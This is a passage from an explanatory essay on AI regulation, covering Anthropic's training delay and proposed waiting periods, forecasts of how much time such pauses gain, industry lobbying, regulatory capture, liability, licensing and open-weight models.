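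Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company needed time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

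Two groups of forecasters estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

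| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model | See next row | Superintelligence 126 days later |
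| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated 2 months later, nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later | Not estimated |

The six-week postponement gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than two or three days. A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model, but while they wait, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they aren't independent, and Lifland describes his estimates as highly uncertain.

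### Money against limits, and for them

Parts of the same industry have spent heavily to prevent strict rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates). It supports politicians who prefer one light set of national rules to separate state laws, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to disclosures, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

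In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stricter AI rules. All these sums predate most of the campaign for the November 2026 midterms, so the final totals will be higher.

The amounts are small beside what the companies have at stake. Anthropic alone now takes in $125 million about every 16 hours. But money could still protect AI even when the companies spend little on lobbying. In the lobbying contest described earlier, makers with a huge stake spend only about as much as their organised opponents stand to lose, because further spending would hardly improve their chances. If Congress came close to passing a law that would cost the companies tens of billions of dollars, they might spend far more.

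The makers also aren't all on the same side, although the idea of a contest assumes they are. The $20 million for stricter rules came from a developer. Brockman helped fund the campaign for light rules and a year later signed a memo supporting shared limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may want strict rules for superintelligence and light ones for everything else.

### Why profitable companies ask for limits

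In September, David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, asked AI companies why they needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) put it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

One answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and makes the world only slightly safer. Suppose two developers would each lose $100 billion in a disaster, and each can either race or slow down. The figures below are invented.

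| Choice | Company's earnings | Chance of disaster | Earnings minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | $10 billion each | 10% | $0 |
| Both slow down | $9 billion each | 2% | $7 billion each |
| Only one slows down | $3 billion for the slower, $17 billion for the faster | 9% | −$6 billion for the slower, $8 billion for the faster |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival races, it gets $0 by racing and loses $6 billion by slowing down. If its rival slows down, it gets $8 billion by racing and $7 billion by slowing down. Yet both prefer a law that slows them equally, because each gets $7 billion if both slow down and $0 if both race. Even a company that cares only about its own money can prefer such a law. The companies may not be able to agree privately to slow down, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wrote that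 some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

Sacks suspects a less respectable motive, *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that Amodei's proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost every developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.15% of its revenue at the late 2026 rate, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would have to close. Stigler thought established industries sought this advantage from regulation.

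The companies' leaders may also believe that AI is dangerous and be willing to lose money to make it safer. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead over rivals for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

The details of the rules a company supports would help to separate these motives. A company that wants to burden small rivals should favour fixed costs and resist exemptions for small developers. Anthropic has supported the opposite in at least one case, when in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law whose strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The waiting period it now proposes would also apply only to models significantly more capable than existing ones,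 so it would slow the leaders and give followers time to catch up. However, a rule that exempts start-ups could hurt a large rival that is less prepared for it.

Voluntary sacrifices would be evidence of sincere belief, but only if they are large. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Other news may have moved the price, but shareholders evidently did not expect the delay to be very costly.

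Share prices could provide a better test if a bill came close to passing. If the bill mainly burdened rivals, Anthropic's shares should rise when it looks more likely to pass, while smaller competitors lose value. If it mainly ended a dangerous race, the shares of all the leading developers might rise together. A company that kept supporting the bill while its shares fell would be more likely to believe in the danger.

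Private conduct would be informative too. Like DuPont with CFCs, an AI company might tell different audiences different things. It might ask for strict rules in public while its lobbyists worked to weaken them. Outsiders could compare the amendments its lobbyists propose with the company's essays. A company that supports limits because it cannot stop alone should also be eager to verify that rivals have slowed down, even if inspectors have to look inside its own offices. Anthropic has begun to let in embedded evaluators, which fits that motive and sincere belief equally well.

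### Precedents for stopping one industry

Heninger argues in an essay for AI Impacts that regulation could stop AI without dramatic changes to the rest of society. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, because safety rules tightened until new plants made no economic sense. The country kept getting richer anyway. Heninger thinks people who say that a long pause on AI would need a worldwide police state are making the same mistake that someone in 1978 might have made about nuclear power.

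One objection to slowing AI is that research would move to a country with weaker rules. Heninger replies that most of an industry's innovation happens in one or a few cities, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation seldom reappears elsewhere. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but he points out that their vaccines were less effective. He also expects a long pause to slow the search for cheaper ways to train models, because investors and engineers would leave the field. The pause would then reduce the private profit that might otherwise have ended it. He admits that effective bans take a concerted effort and that most of his historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

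The size of AI's revenue has weakened one of his arguments. He wrote in 2023 that policymakers did not know that AI would make a country rich and had only heard people say so, as they had about many overhyped technologies. Policymakers now have more evidence. The main precedents he relied on, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, also offered private companies much less than AI does.

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from history. They expect any country that refuses to adopt advanced AI to fall far behind the rest, so restraint can only be temporary. They cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated. But smuggling was possible because the machines already existed, which would not be true of a model that no company had trained. Heninger considers preventing an invention much easier than preventing its spread.

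If only one country stopped training frontier AI, its competitors could still do so. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could let Chinese companies win. Restricting physical equipment offers some protection. Cody, who is sceptical of controls on software, accepts that restrictions on chip-making machines have slowed China's progress, because the machines are heavy and only a few companies make them.

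How much this disagreement matters depends on how long a pause needs to last. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, temporary restraint would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international agreement.

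### Taxes and liability

If the capture hypothesis is right, a tax on profits might make restraint easier by reducing what the makers stand to lose. In the lobbying contest, makers with $20 billion at stake had an 87% chance of defeating opponents with $3 billion at stake. A 30% tax would cut the makers' stake to $14 billion and their chance to 82%, which is a small effect. At present, a profit tax would also collect almost nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither makes much profit. A tax on computing power would affect them immediately.

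Taxes also give the government a financial stake in the business. In the example, it would collect $6 billion a year and lose that income if it banned the product. This can lead governments to protect an industry they meant to weaken, as happened with tobacco. In 1998, American cigarette companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. In 2003, an Illinois court told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. More than thirty states asked for a smaller bond because they feared losing their payments.

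The tobacco payments were a legal settlement, and lawsuits can change a company's behaviour in ways a profit tax can't. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model six months early, but doing so has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. Under a profit tax, releasing early would still be more profitable.

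Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. If the developer is worth only $100 billion, it can lose at most that amount, so it puts its expected loss at $1 billion and releases the model. A company worth $1 trillion would wait. Liability therefore restrains rich companies more effectively than poor ones, and it may push the most dangerous work towards start-ups with little to lose. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, if any insurer would cover the risk.

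Amodei would keep existing liability rules and add regulation, so a company that complied with an AI law could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient on its own. The prospect of lawsuits may also discourage a company from looking for evidence of harm, as the history of research on leaded petrol suggests.

### Licences

Without a licensing system, critics have to campaign against a product that already has customers. A licensing system makes the developer lose income every day until it satisfies the regulator, which gives it a financial reason to do safety work. Under the June controls, which worked roughly this way, Anthropic trained and tested a new filter in less than three weeks, although it considered the original problem minor.

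The same pressure can produce concessions that have nothing to do with safety. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that can block a developer's revenue could demand changes to its model's answers. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company's release to help a competitor he has invested in. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and to let companies challenge restrictions in court. These protections would make abuse harder but would also slow decisions about a technology that changes every few months.

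A licence can also strengthen the industry it was meant to restrain. If it keeps out newcomers, as airline regulation did, existing companies will have more money at stake in any later dispute about stricter rules.

Requiring licences only for public release would give developers another reason to keep their strongest models in-house. Fewer outsiders could examine those models, and the danger of AI that improves itself would remain. Amodei's proposed law would avoid these problems by covering training and use inside the company. Lifland supports the power to regulate both, although he expects judgements to be contested because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor.

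### Paying for safer substitutes

DuPont stopped fighting limits on CFCs once it expected to make money from the replacements. A government could try to give AI developers a similar reason to accept restraint by promising to buy safer products. It might pay for medicines discovered with narrow systems that can design proteins but can't write software or act on their own. It could also pay a fixed yearly fee for access to a model, as in antibiotic subscriptions, so that the developer wouldn't earn more by distributing it widely.

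Customers value frontier AI largely because it can do many things. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, just as a robot that cleans a room by itself is more useful than a better vacuum cleaner. If they are right, narrow systems could satisfy many customers but not the ones who would pay most. Narrow systems also wouldn't satisfy a government that feared a rival's more capable weapons.

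Subsidies for safer AI could even speed up the dangerous kind, because they would pay for chips, data centres and engineers' training that a company could later use to build it. Amodei acknowledges a related tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but its lead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz doesn't think the influence justifies the acceleration, because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

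### Competition from open models

Open-weight models reduce what the leading developers can charge, and so reduce those developers' stake in defeating restrictions. If competition from free models cut that stake from $20 billion to $5 billion, the developers' chance of winning the contest over restrictions would fall from 87% to 62.5%. A government could encourage this without taxes or bans, by letting other companies publish their models or paying them to do so.

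But a cheaper technology attracts more users, some of whom will defend it, and chip makers would still have a stake. The industry's total stake could therefore fall much less than the developers' share.

Even if governments managed to pass a restriction on open models, it might achieve little. The central difficulty, according to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The June order took effect at once because Anthropic ran its models on computers it controlled and could turn them off. No company could have turned off a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Open models may therefore make restrictions easier to pass but much harder to enforce, as happened with free encryption software in the 1990s. They could also encourage the leading companies to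 spend less on safety if falling prices left those companies short of money.

### Decision-makers with no share in the profits

A final approach leaves profits unchanged and gives the decision to people who don't share in them. Lifland concedes that government power to block models has many serious problems, but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Embedded evaluators apply the same idea inside a company. They would see what employees see, but wouldn't own shares that might lose value if they reported a problem.

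It may be hard to find anyone with no share in the gains from AI. Governments expect tax revenue and military advantages, so their officials may want a model as much as its developer does. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, or hope to work there later, may hesitate to criticise it. Critics of the June order had a different concern, because they thought the officials involved had a grudge against Anthropic.

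Complete independence has drawbacks too. An AI regulator might be too cautious for fear of blame, like the review boards that judge medical experiments, and delay a system that could discover new medicines. If it refused too often, developers and their customers would have a strong reason to ask Congress to replace it with a friendlier one. Fixed deadlines and published reasons for refusals would make excessive caution easier to see, but a tight deadline could force the regulator to approve a model before understanding the risks.
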